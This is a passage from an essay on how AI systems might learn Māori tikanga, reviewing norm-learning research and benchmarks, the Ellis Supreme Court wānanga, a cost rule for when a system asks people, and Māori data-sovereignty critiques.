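Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a working learner based on this idea. Their agents are program-controlled players in a simulated world of apple fields and a river. Agents gain reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly if agents strip a field or let the river become polluted. Some land is marked as belonging to particular agents. Each agent has the role of cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

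A norm in this model is a function *v* that takes an agent's history *h*, meaning everything the agent has done and the situations it did them in. The function returns *v(h)* = 0 if the agent has complied and *v(h)* = 1 if it has broken the norm. There are two forms:

- **A prohibition** pairs a type of action with a forbidden result. For example, an agent may not move onto a square if the square has apples on it and lies in someone else's territory.
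- **An obligation** has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, a cleaner must have cleaned it within 20 steps.

The learner starts with a prior probability for each possible set of norms *N* and revises it as it watches:

P(*N* | conduct) ∝ P(conduct | *N*) × P(*N*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the learner rescales the results so that they add up to one. The hard part is P(conduct | *N*), the chance that agents would act as they did if they were following *N*. To estimate it, the learner uses planning to calculate how much long-run reward *Q* each available action would bring an agent that wanted both to get apples and to keep the norms. It then assumes that agents choose each action with probability proportional to e^*Q*.

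Suppose an agent can take an apple from a neighbour's land or walk past. With no norm, taking it might be worth 2 to the agent and walking past 0, so the agent would walk past about 12% of the time. If a norm made taking the apple worth −2, the agent would walk past about 88% of the time. An observer who saw the agent walk past would therefore multiply the odds that the norm exists by a little over seven.

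Oldenburg and Tan gave the learner 68 candidate norms. Any combination might be in force, so there are about 300 quintillion possible sets, far too many to check. The learner therefore keeps a separate probability for each norm and updates it as if that norm were the only one in force. This shortcut, called a mean-field approximation, requires only 68 small updates, but the learner cannot detect when one norm makes another redundant. For example, a cleaner who always cleans the river at 30% pollution also satisfies a norm of cleaning it at 40%, so the learner may learn both.

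The agent then acts on these probabilities in one of two ways. With *thresholding*, it follows every norm whose probability is above a cut-off, which suits cases where breaking a norm has serious consequences. With *sampling*, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follows it for a while (ten steps in one experiment) and draws again, so it tries out norms it is unsure of. In both cases the designers built in a disincentive to breaking norms, so the agents were motivated to comply without any punishment.

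### What happened in the simulations

Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times. In the basic experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps. Earlier systems that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world, had needed millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because its learner started with a list that included the correct norms and a good model of how its world worked.

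The learner was better at identifying real norms than at rejecting norms that did not exist. The table counts a norm as learned once its probability reached 95%. Recall is the share of real norms that the learner found, and precision is the share of learned norms that were real.

| Norms in force | Recall after 75 steps | Precision after 75 steps | Recall after 300 steps | Precision after 300 steps |
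|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 15% | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 37% | 24% | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 25% | 47% | 83% | 32% |

With five norms in force, roughly two-thirds of the norms the learner had accepted by the end were false. Watching for longer raised recall but lowered precision. Some of the false norms were near-duplicates of real ones, and others came from coincidences. For example, the cleaner never let the river become more than 55% polluted, so the agents never moved about at such times, and the learner inferred that doing so was forbidden.

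The learner also made the opposite mistake of doubting a norm that did exist. Farmers were obliged to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner around the map to do so. Because they often failed, the learner's average confidence that this norm existed was still only 0.4 after 300 steps.

Another experiment tested whether norms could outlast the agents who first held them. It used six agents, two in each role, and replaced each one at the end of its lifespan with a newcomer that had little belief in any norm. The experiment began with three experienced agents and ran for three generations. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, since each newcomer could learn it from all five of the others. The obligations died out even when agents lived for 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and sampling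 made agents abandon long tasks halfway, which left less to observe. In this simulation at least, norms specific to one role were much more fragile than those everyone followed.

Oldenburg and Tan also put three learning agents together with no experienced agent to copy. The agents came to agree on some norms by trying them out and watching one another. Oldenburg and Tan measured this agreement using two averages of the probabilities the agents gave each norm. If two agents give a norm a 99% chance and the third gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 66%, but the geometric mean (here, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is only 21%. The geometric mean is high only when all three agents think the norm is likely, and in the experiment it eventually rose sharply. Many of the norms the agents settled on served no purpose, but agents built to dislike breaking norms will follow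 useless norms as faithfully as useful ones.

### What the learner has to be given

The method depends on strong assumptions. Somebody has to list the candidate norms in advance. The learner can choose only among the 68 listed norms, so if the real norm is missing, it will probably settle on whichever listed ones fit best. The method also assumes that the learner observes everything every agent does, even when no other agent is near.

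The learner knows the other agents' desires as well. In the simulation they all want apples, so an agent that walks past one must have a reason. If some agents disliked apples, walking past one would be much weaker evidence of a norm. Finally, the learner assumes that everyone else knows and follows one shared set of norms. It therefore doesn't have to work out what each agent believes about the norms, but it cannot represent two groups that disagree about them. None of these assumptions is obviously true of tikanga.

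Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could relax the first assumption. A model could use its training text to propose norms in ordinary language, and assess whether conduct complies with each one. Other researchers have since worked with real human conduct, and with language models that generate their own hypotheses.

### Learning from real people

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make observed behaviour sensible. They recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game. The player nearer the onions could help the player on the other side of the kitchen by passing some across, though this took time. In the first round, Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants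 passed 0.14.

The team then trained one agent on each group's play. The agent trained on Latino participants valued sharing more, in the original kitchen and in six new layouts, and gave more away in a different game about donating money. To apply the agents' training to the donation game, the researchers linked "the other player has an onion" to "the other player has the resource" by hand. They did not check whether people from the two groups differ in that game as the agents did.

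The data come from real human conduct, which Oldenburg and Tan did not use, but the agents learned only a group's average generosity. Inverse reinforcement learning expresses everything as reward, so it cannot distinguish people who share because they enjoy it from people who share because they feel they must. Tan and Ong's approach at least tries to separate the two. The averages also shifted easily. Participants who received help in the second round shared far more in the third, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round.

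Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, put into words the norms they learned from observing people. They recorded 3,456 encounters between pairs drawn from 96 participants, with one person controlling a pedestrian and the other a car approaching the same crossing. Each wanted to cross first, but a collision heavily penalised both. By comparing encounters that went well with those that went badly, the researchers found three principles: the outcome becomes clear early, one side claims priority while the other yields, and both recognise who has the advantage of position and speed.

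When the researchers wrote these principles into the prompts of five language models, the models coordinated better with recorded human play. An instruction only to put safety first had made their play overly cautious. The team then trained a smaller, faster system on the same principles to play live against people. Its total score was nearly four times the baseline's and 43% higher than people achieved with one another.

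The study suggests that researchers could derive principles from what people do and then write them down for anyone to read and dispute. However, the study's researchers could sort good encounters from bad because the game kept score. Someone studying a series of welcomes on a marae would first have to find out which ones had gone well, and from whose point of view.

Video might eventually supply much more conduct to learn from. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about what a person should do next in clips filmed from that person's viewpoint. When models answered them, more than 70% of the errors came from poor reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25% from misreading the scene. Giving a model similar examples improved its performance by 10% on clips it had not seen. *VideoNorms* (2025) extends this work to two cultures, and *NormAct* (2026) tests whether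 a household agent acts on unstated norms like queueing or turning off taps. These benchmarks mostly cover norms that could have appeared in a model's training text, so they cannot show whether it would learn an unfamiliar norm by watching.

### Language models as newcomers

Several 2026 experiments do test that by placing a language model in a group with a hidden norm. In most of them, the group sets an example and also reacts to breaches. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains that such reactions, or sanctions, correct the person at fault and also show everyone who sees or hears about them what the group considers normal. A good learner should therefore benefit from other people's mistakes.

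*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested six models in simulated group chats, over 6,000 episodes in total. One group of friends might expect dark jokes in response to bad news and react badly to earnest sympathy. After the group showed disapproval, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down or changed its approach 84.3% of the time, and the weakest model, Mistral Medium 3.1, did so 57.6% of the time. Models responded better to direct criticism (80.4%) than to mockery (61.4%). The measure also counts an apology, so a model that apologises whenever somebody objects could score well without understanding what it did wrong.

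The better evidence of learning is that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to break a norm less often after their first mistake if they had already seen more examples of others following it. The correlations were modest, at −0.33 and −0.24, and the four open-weight models showed no clear effect. Habits from training also interfered with learning, and every model complied less with groups that expected formal address than with groups that expected informality.

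*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used norms and sanctions that were harder to recognise. A newcomer joined a group of models discussing difficult exam questions, where members had to follow an arbitrary convention, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the convention, the others withheld their reasoning and replied only "No response." Even a frontier model could not learn the norm from a record of past discussions alone. A separate component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages helped, but more with some of the 48 norms than with others.

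The researchers then gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied the quirks along with the norm, and the components that were best at following norms also tended to copy the most quirks. Children also copy pointless actions, but less so when copying leaves them worse off. Wynn and colleagues tested whether the same was true of the models by limiting answers to 200 words and adding quirks that used up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet. The models kept copying, and both their accuracy and their compliance with the real norm fell steeply.

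*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) is the closest match to the cemetery example. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated place, such as a café or clothes shop, among other agents who follow one of 50 arbitrary norms about where to walk, how to queue or who may sit where. When anyone breaks the norm, a red cross that everyone can see appears over them. The newcomer writes down its best guess at the norm as it goes, and then has to complete new tasks without ever breaking the norm.

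| Newcomer | Completed the task with no breach |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result on each norm | 88.0% |

The human figure covers 25 of the norms and takes the best of about four people on each, so it shows that the norms can be learned but is weak evidence of how well a typical person would do. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two results is more informative. The model could nearly always follow a norm once it knew it, so its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

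Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely copying, by adding an irrelevant shared habit to the eight norms it had mastered. It never mistook the habit for the norm, and its results stayed perfect on six of the eight. These results are more encouraging than those of Wynn and colleagues, perhaps because a red cross is a much clearer signal than silence. Feedback in real communities is probably clearer than silence but less clear than a red cross, though a guest who makes a mistake may get no visible reaction at all.

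The models in NormGym learned mainly by breaking the norm themselves. Their guesses improved less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It then saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but dropped it only when it was sanctioned for its own move. The human participants reported learning mostly from watching others, or from a mixture of watching and their own mistakes.

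Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, but it still made almost no use of what other agents did.

These models are therefore weak at the kind of learning that makes watching attractive. A newcomer to a simulated café can learn from its own breaches and receive only a few red crosses. On a marae, some of those breaches would be hara, and the people it had wronged would be owed a response.

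## The view that tikanga has to be asked for, from those who hold it

A guest who does not know what to do on a marae can usually avoid a hara by asking somebody. Some people think a machine, or whoever runs it, should ask too. On this view, developers should put little of tikanga's content into a system and concentrate on how it asks.

### Why a good guess is not enough

The obvious reason to ask those who hold tikanga is that they have local knowledge a model lacks. This reason will probably weaken as models keep getting better at guessing that knowledge.

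Asking also gives people a say in what is theirs to decide, and better guessing can't replace that. If the travelling elders in Temara's story had correctly predicted that their hosts would set the kawa aside, they could have carried their companion's body away in the night without asking. The man would have ended up in the same grave, but the elders would have insulted their hosts, and nobody would have called it tika, because the hosts' agreement was part of what made taking him home right.

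This seems the strongest argument for asking, because it holds even if a system could predict people's answers perfectly. It applies to decisions that belong to particular people, such as what should happen to a body, a treasure or a story, but not to learning what manaakitanga means, which needs nobody's permission.

### How the Supreme Court asked

New Zealand's courts have had to work out how an outside institution can ask for tikanga well. They did so most fully in the case of Peter Ellis, who was not Māori. In 1993 a jury convicted Ellis, a Christchurch childcare worker, of 16 counts of sexual offending against seven children. He maintained his innocence. The Supreme Court gave him leave to appeal in July 2019, but he died that September, before the hearing. The court then had to decide whether the appeal could continue without him, and it explained how it decided in *Peter Hugh McGregor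 Ellis v R* (2022).

When the first hearing opened on 14 November 2019, neither side had raised tikanga. Glazebrook (2023), in *Tikanga and Culture in the Supreme Court*, recalls raising it from the bench. She asked the Solicitor-General, appearing for the Crown, about settlements with Māori that show miscarriages of justice affect families for generations. Justice Joseph Williams, who had drafted *He Aha Te Tikanga Maori* two decades earlier, said it was a "very Anglo approach" to argue that the dead have nothing left to protect. In tikanga, he said, an ancestor has even more reputation to protect.

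The lawyers asked for time to prepare. The next day the Court sent them three questions: whether tikanga was relevant to any part of the decision, which aspects of it were, and how the Court should take them into account.

Both sides then agreed to convene a wānanga of tikanga experts, though the Court had not ordered one. Mead and Temara were among nine experts who attended some or all of it on 10 and 11 December. None had any connection with Ellis, the complainants or their families. On the first day, the experts discussed the issues freely, with Māori lawyers there to look after them and explain points of law. On the second day, they met all the lawyers in the case.

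The experts agreed on a few short statements. In the one about this case, they said that an allegation of hara affects a person's mana, and by implication their whakapapa and whanaungatanga, and that this continues after death. Mead and Temara expanded the statements into a longer document, dated 31 January 2020, which all the other experts supported. They were unsure whether the hara was the offending or the conviction of an innocent man. But they said the Court had begun to address it by granting leave, and leaving that process unfinished might cause a further hara. They advised that "death itself does not close the door", but left the decision to the Court, which they compared to a rangatira deciding by its own principles.

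The experts also spent much of their time on the broader question of whether tikanga should be a source of the common law at all. Some feared that courts would misappropriate it or apply it wrongly. In the end the experts supported its use, but insisted that courts follow processes that preserve its integrity. They suggested calling for expert statements, training judges and letting the Māori Law Society make submissions. The lawyers would probably have learned much less about these worries if they had sent each expert a questionnaire about the appeal.

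### What the judges did with the answer

The Court heard argument about the statement in June 2020 and announced in September that the appeal would continue. It published its reasons for continuing it two years later, when it also allowed the appeal. The judges all agreed that tikanga has a place in the common law, but they split three to two on whether this appeal should continue.

Chief Justice Helen Winkelmann and Justice Williams included tikanga in their test. Justice Glazebrook adapted a Canadian test and did not add tikanga as a separate factor. She would have let the appeal continue without considering tikanga, though tikanga confirmed her view that the test should include the reputation of the dead and the interests of victims' families. Justices O'Regan and Arnold accepted her test but would have ended the appeal. The complainants were by then in their thirties and had lived with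 the case for most of their lives.

The experts' answer therefore did not determine the result. The Crown used it to argue that the Court could restore ea by revoking leave, while Ellis's lawyers used it to argue that ea required the appeal to go on. By asking, the judges learned which considerations mattered in tikanga, but they still had to weigh them.

The three majority judges said that how a court should find out what tikanga requires depends on the case. Winkelmann added that a court's task does not include developing the content of tikanga. Williams was uncomfortable with treating Indigenous law the way courts usually treat foreign law, as a fact for expert witnesses to prove. He also wrote that judges have "neither the mandate nor the expertise" to declare what tikanga is.

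O'Regan and Arnold did not settle the method. They noted that nobody had argued against using tikanga, and preferred to wait for a case in which tikanga changed the outcome and opposing lawyers had tested it. Glazebrook has since accepted that the majority's remarks on method can be seen as obiter (not binding on later courts). *Ellis* is therefore better evidence that an outside institution can ask carefully than that it must.

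### Cheaper ways for a court to ask

Glazebrook calls the wānanga the "Rolls Royce" version and thinks time and cost will rule it out in most cases. The Supreme Court of New Zealand describes several other options for courts, as do Brown and colleagues in their account of the Law Commission's study.

| Route | Who supplies the tikanga | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions and published works | The parties' lawyers | Simple points that nobody disputes |
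| Expert statement or evidence | Experts whom the parties call | Points that need expertise but not a gathering |
| Court-appointed pūkenga | Independent experts who report to the judge | Complex, subtle or new questions |
| Referral to the Māori Appellate Court | Judges of that court, whose answer binds the High Court | Conflicting experts, new questions with little guidance, or answers that may affect future cases |
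| Arbitration | Arbitrators whom the parties choose | Disputes that both sides want tikanga to govern |

Judges have already appointed pūkenga. In one case under the law on customary rights to the coast, the judge appointed two and attached their report to the judgment. The Law Commission has also proposed a specialist panel of High Court judges, a wider role for the Māori Land Court, and pūkenga who would sit as commissioners of the High Court, which would need new legislation.

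An answer obtained by referral has more force than an expert's opinion. But it comes from state court judges, who may have no connection with the hapū whose tikanga is in question. A court that wants a binding answer may therefore have to get it from someone less close to the people who keep the norm in force.

### What an AI system would need

A court can ask about tikanga only after somebody notices that a question of tikanga arises. In *Ellis*, a judge's remark raised the question. A model that drafts a hospital's letters about stored tissue samples would have to detect such questions without a prompt, which requires some information about tapu. Even a system designed to ask therefore needs some written principles to identify matters it isn't equipped to handle alone.

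Who should be asked about tikanga depends on whose decision it is. The people of a marae can say how they welcome visitors, a family can say what should happen to its dead, and pūkenga can explain a concept. The experts in *Ellis* were independent, which suited a court that wanted impartial advice. But O'Regan and Arnold observed that in a tikanga process the complainants and their families would have had an active role in reaching ea, and a criminal appeal gave them no such role. A developer who consults only a panel of experts will probably also leave out the people most affected.

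The wording of the question matters too. The Court asked whether tikanga was relevant, which aspects were relevant, and how to use them, so the experts could object to how the lawyers saw the problem. A developer who asks a community to approve a finished list of principles has already decided what the discussion will be about.

Many arrangements also let people advise but give them no further power over how their answer is used. In AI Forum NZ's *Kāhui Māori Atamai Iahiko*, a Māori panel that Taiuru chairs, the members' role is to "advise and support" the organisation. The experts in *Ellis* had slightly more protection, because the Court published their full statement with its judgment and anyone could compare the two, but they could not withdraw the statement.

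A developer could let people see where a system has used their answer, and let them correct or withdraw it. This is fairly easy if the answer is stored in a separate database that the model retrieves from. It is much harder once the developer has trained the model on the answer, because nobody can simply find it in the model and delete it.

### When to stop and ask

A system that asked about everything would be useless, and it would exhaust the people it asked. A simple rule is to compare the expected loss from guessing with the cost of asking. Let *p* be the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, *L* the harm a wrong guess would do, and *C* the cost of asking, including other people's time. The system should ask when

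*p* × *L* > *C*

The table applies the rule to three cases, with invented numbers on a single scale of harm.

| Decision | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *C* | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to greet a marae office in an email | 20% | 5 | 1 | 10 | No |
| Who speaks first at a ceremony | 20% | 200 | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| Where a hospital takes a body | 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 10 | Yes |

The system is a tenth as likely to be wrong about the body as about the speakers, but a mistake about the body would do ten times the harm, so it should ask in both cases. If the people it asks are sometimes wrong too, *p* should be the amount by which asking reduces the chance of a mistake.

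This version of the rule covers only the need for information. Suppose a better model got the chance of a mistake about the body down to 0.4%. The expected loss would fall to 8, less than the cost of asking, and the system would stop consulting the family. To prevent this, the rule needs another term, *W*, for the wrong of bypassing people who had a right to decide. The system commits that wrong even when its guess is correct, so it should ask when

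*p* × *L* + *W* > *C*

If *W* is 50 in the case of the body, the system should go on asking however accurate it becomes.

The result depends on who estimates the numbers. A model may be confidently wrong about tikanga, in which case its estimate of *p* will be too low. The hospital bears much of the burden of asking while the family suffers the harm, so the hospital has a reason to underestimate *L* and *W*. Those two numbers should come from the people who stand to be harmed. Glazebrook's advice to courts is a version of the same rule without the arithmetic. She would choose a method according to the issues, the significance of tikanga to the case, accessibility and cost. Neither version helps much when nobody can be asked, because a guess is not made safe by how hard it is to ask.

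### Who controls the data and the algorithm

A rule for when to ask doesn't give people the power to make a developer follow it. Advocates of Māori data sovereignty want Māori to have that power. They hold that Māori data should be subject to Māori laws and governance, and they define that data to include information about Māori people, language, culture and environments. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports the technologist Amber Craig's view that data is a living taonga, or treasure, with its own mauri, whakapapa and tapu, and that people look after it rather than own it.

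In *Māori algorithmic sovereignty*, Brown, Wilson and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to algorithms, using six principles from data sovereignty. They argue that Māori laws and governance should apply to any algorithm that uses Māori data or is applied to Māori individuals, groups or environments. A hospital triage system used on Māori patients could therefore fall under Māori governance even if its developers trained it entirely on foreign data.

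| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga (authority) | Māori control how others use their data and can store it in Aotearoa |
| Whakapapa (relationships) | Users know where the data came from and consider future harm |
| Whanaungatanga (obligations) | Those who hold the data answer to the people it came from |
| Kotahitanga (collective benefit) | Māori benefit as groups as well as individuals, and build a data workforce |
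| Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Use depends on free, prior and informed consent |
| Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) | Māori decide which data is tapu and which is noa |

They use "algorithm" to mean the whole process of decisions around the computation, from the motives for building it to its funding, design and maintenance. So a developer who first consults Māori shortly before release has already made most of those decisions.

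Sovereignty determines who governs a system, but it does not guarantee good answers. A Māori organisation could run a model on its own servers and still get the kawa of another marae wrong if it didn't ask the people there.

### What Māori organisations have built

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the Far North, has had working language tools for years. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading phrases. It collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days and used the recordings to build speech recognition. It has kept control of the data instead of handing it to a large technology company.

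The Waikato Herald reports that Te Taka Keegan's team at the University of Waikato has made a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect with the help of Māori language experts. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026), Keegan calls the wider aim "sovereign AI", in which Māori keep control of their language, knowledge and data. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *AI at work in Aotearoa* records that he showed members of Parliament a Māori-speaking AI in August 2025. These tools help machines recognise and produce spoken Māori, which is a different task from advising people on what is tika.

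*Tikanga in technology* (Whaanga, Hudson and Anderson, 2025) describes a research programme on tikanga. In a linked project called Ātea, computer scientists wanted to make a digital reconstruction of the meeting house at Te Rau Aroha, a marae in Bluff. The marae's leaders first invited them and their families to stay, so that each side could learn who the others were. As a test, the leaders then gave the team one story to work with, about the navigator Tama Rereti, which one of them had already published as a book. The team would get access to the house and to stories about whakapapa only if it handled this story with enough understanding and care.

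The team passed, and built a detailed virtual house where people in different cities can meet and listen to recorded storytellers. The marae released its knowledge in stages and could refuse to release the next, a power that the experts in *Ellis* lacked.

Some questions came up only once people used the virtual house. Visitors felt uncomfortable seeing their digital bodies wearing shoes indoors, and some wondered whether they should have gone through a pōwhiri before their first visit. A master's student later built a virtual pōwhiri. These questions would have been hard to think of at the start, which is a reason to keep asking after a system is running.

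The researchers also held more than ten one-to-one wānanga with Temara. He composed three karakia, one for preparing the digital pathway, one for building the technology and one for using the knowledge it holds. The researchers had been wary of making a digital twin of him, but changed their minds when he spoke of the potential of his grandchildren talking with such an avatar. An outsider reasoning from the tapu of the dead might well have ruled the idea out, so asking can also correct an overly cautious guess.

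Other parts of the programme were less advanced in February 2025. The team had returned more than 1,000 audio files to the iwi Ngāti Maniapoto and had a prototype repository for them. It had also designed access rights based on membership of whānau, hapū and iwi. But it was still working with Temara to finish the framework for how to behave in virtual spaces.

The partnership between Toitū AI and Te Puna Ora o Mataatua is at an earlier stage, having announced goals but no working system. Waatea News' *Māori-Led AI* reported in August 2026 that the two organisations aim to develop AI grounded in tikanga. Toitū's founder, Dan Te Whenua Walker, wants systems that work with communities and do not make decisions for them. The partners expect to explore uses in housing, health and family services.

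### Asking many people or a few

Some AI developers have asked the public for norms on a much larger scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements online and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into principles, and Anthropic trained a model on them. About half of the concepts and values in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The model did as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias across nine social dimensions.

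The Nukutere Model came from a much smaller group. For his doctorate, Petera Hudson worked with his extended family through online wānanga, meetings, interviews and observation. Family members identified 21 elements of Māori knowledge and tikanga, which he grouped into five factors. Whaanga and colleagues report no test of a system built on these factors, so only the American project shows what happened when developers trained a model on what a group had produced.

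A vote gives everyone equal weight, whether or not they know the norm or help keep it in force. That is reasonable for a chatbot anybody might use, but 1,000 New Zealanders voting online would have no standing to change the kawa of a marae. Ten conversations with one expert, even one as respected as Temara, cannot show how many others would agree. The wānanga in *Ellis* was a compromise between these approaches. It brought together nine people who had standing and could challenge one another before they answered.

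### Cost, delay and the choice of experts

Asking places a heavy burden on a small number of people. If every hospital, council and school in the country ran a system that put questions to pūkenga, the same few elders would spend their days answering them. Operators should pay them, but payment would not increase the number of elders. Reusing answers helps more. Mead and Temara's statement contains a general account of tikanga, which other courts can consult, and a conclusion about one appeal, which they should not treat as a rule. A system could store answers with similar limits, recording who gave each one, for which place and occasion, and when someone should ask again.

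Delay looks like a worse problem. The wānanga was held 26 days after Glazebrook's question, and the statement is dated 78 days after the question. A grieving family cannot wait that long for a hospital to decide how to move a body. But the family is usually in the building, and a nurse can take a minute to ask whether staff should do anything first. The hospital can hold longer discussions with local iwi before it switches the system on, to settle what staff should ask and whom they should call when the family is unsure.

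Choosing the right experts is harder. The Solicitor-General, whose side opposed the appeal, invited Mead and Temara, but the lawyers for both sides had agreed to the process and chose the experts. A developer usually has no opponent to satisfy and can pick people who are likely to approve. It could instead let communities nominate their own representatives. It could also publish the names and any disagreements, and give those it left out a way to object. This would make it harder to hand-pick a friendly panel, though an iwi authority and one of its hapū might still both claim the right to answer.

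People asked about tikanga are free to refuse to answer. Some Māori critics doubt that the courts should handle tikanga at all, and a developer who asks in good faith may hear the same doubt about AI.

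## The view that tikanga should not be carried into outside systems

Some Māori lawyers and scholars want courts to leave tikanga alone because they expect outsiders to distort it once they have the power to state and apply it. Some other lawyers and politicians also want courts to leave it alone, because people outside the community might have to obey norms they cannot look up. Both groups have mostly argued about judges, but their arguments matter for AI too. A developer who puts tikanga into a model is another outsider stating it, and the model's users may not know where its norms came from.

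### The power to define tikanga

The lawyer Annette Sykes made the Māori objection in December 2020, in a lecture in memory of Nin Tomas. *The Myth of Tikanga in the Pākehā Law* (Sykes, 2021) draws on the jurist Moana Jackson to list the powers that made up a rangatira's mana. She puts the power to define first, ahead of others that include the powers to protect, to decide and to reconcile people after conflict. Judges take over the power to define when they settle what a Māori concept means, however sympathetic or well informed they are.

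Sykes also draws on the legal scholar Ani Mikaere, who calls tikanga the "first law" of the country. If Mikaere is right, tikanga never needed a court's permission to be law. Yet state officials still decide whether to recognise it, on what terms and how far.

Sykes's main example is te Tiriti o Waitangi, the treaty that Māori leaders signed with the Crown in 1840. In the 1980s, the courts began to develop "principles" of the treaty. She thinks these simply affirmed the Crown's sovereignty and showed contempt for Māori authority. Her example matters for anyone planning to write tikanga down as principles, because whoever draws out the principles chooses what to leave out, and later readers tend to work from the principles alone.

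Sykes sees a similar pattern in criminal sentencing. In a 2018 case, a judge took 30% off a Māori offender's sentence, partly on evidence about the effects of colonisation. She admires the judgment but points out that the offender still got only a discount within the colonial system. In a murder case six years earlier, the judge said that tikanga was relevant to sentencing but could not "drive it".

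*Ellis* troubled her for a different reason. She asked why the courts had waited for a Pākehā man's appeal to consider tikanga in this way, when the cases of Rua Kēnana or Teina Pora (a Māori man who spent two decades in prison for a murder he did not commit) could have raised the same point. She also thought the lawyers should have spoken of Ellis's honour rather than his mana, which in her view comes down from the atua (gods) and depends on a relationship with the land through whakapapa. She knew that pūkenga had advised otherwise but kept her view. If she is right, even after careful consultation a concept can be applied to a case it does not fit.

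Roberts (2024), in *A New Era of Tikanga Jurisprudence*, reports that Jackson considered the common law "inherently assimilative" and likely to distort tikanga. Roberts also describes a case in which a litigant nearly distorted it. A court had ordered a trustee to repay money she had misused, and when the hapū trust tried to recover it in 2023, her lawyer argued that enforcement would sever her family's ties to their land. The lawyer had time to find a tikanga expert but did not produce one. The judge, who had previously sat in the Māori Land Court, checked public records himself and found no evidence linking her to the groups with authority over that land. A judge without his background might well have missed this. A trustee in the same position today could ask a chatbot to write the argument, which would probably sound more authoritative than it should.

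Sykes and Jackson objected mainly to who was in control. Jackson opposed bringing tikanga into the common law under New Zealand's existing constitutional arrangements, and Sykes wants constitutional change that would give Māori a justice system based on tikanga. Much of their criticism would therefore not apply to an AI system that Māori built and governed for their own purposes.

### AI companies and Māori knowledge

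Amber Craig makes a similar case about control of data. Hill reports that in her November 2026 workshop, Craig compared current data and AI systems with the Doctrine of Discovery, the old European legal idea that Christian powers could claim lands they "discovered". Colonial surveyors mapped Māori land before settlers and the Crown took it, and Craig thinks companies are now doing something similar with knowledge. She expects them to collect it, make money from it and sell it back to Māori with a promise to tell them about their own whakapapa. Earlier that year, other Māori experts had warned of a new form of digital colonisation, according to Husband's *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (2026).

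The worry about selling knowledge back goes further than the complaint about courts. A judgment mainly affects the parties and later litigants, while people could come to learn tikanga from a popular chatbot. Colonisation left many Māori without relatives who could teach them, and some may find it easier to ask a machine than to arrive at a marae as a stranger. If the machine is slightly wrong, its version could gradually become common practice. Only people who already knew the tikanga would notice the error, and they would have little reason to ask the machine.

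In response, Craig and others at Papawai Marae are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it on their own land. This would give them control over future uses of the data, but it would not undo any model training a company had already done with it.

### Whether a machine can answer for a wrong

Sykes was talking about courts, but her account of mana suggests a further argument about machines. A machine has no ancestors to inherit mana from, so it has no mana to lose. If it gives a family bad advice, its standing does not suffer as a pūkenga's would. It cannot owe utu, because it has nothing of its own to give, and an apology from it would not restore anyone's mana. If this is right, a machine can describe tikanga but cannot take part in it, even when Māori own and run the machine.

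A model may be connected to a community through whakapapa, but connection is not enough to make something answerable. People don't expect a greenstone pendant to make amends, even if it is closely connected to the ancestors who wore it. Whakapapa also connects people to the natural world, and Craig says that data has it too, so a model trained on a community's stories perhaps has some connection to that community without being answerable for what it does.

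The story of the dog at Ruatāhuna is a better reply. The dog could not answer for the bite, so its owners did, immediately and with something valuable. Tikanga can therefore deal with harm caused by something that cannot answer for itself, if somebody accepts responsibility for it. A hospital could do this for its software. But the dog had obvious owners, while an AI system has a developer, a seller and a hospital that runs it, and each can blame the others. They should agree, before the system is switched on, who will face the family if it causes a hara.

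The machine still could not speak for the hosts at a welcome or declare a matter ea, because those acts depend on the standing of whoever performs them. Giving information is different, since people learn from Mead's *Tikanga Māori* even though a book, like a machine, has no mana to lose. But Mead put his name to the book and his reputation suffers if it is wrong, whereas most chatbot answers have no named author whose reputation is at risk.

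### The case for certainty

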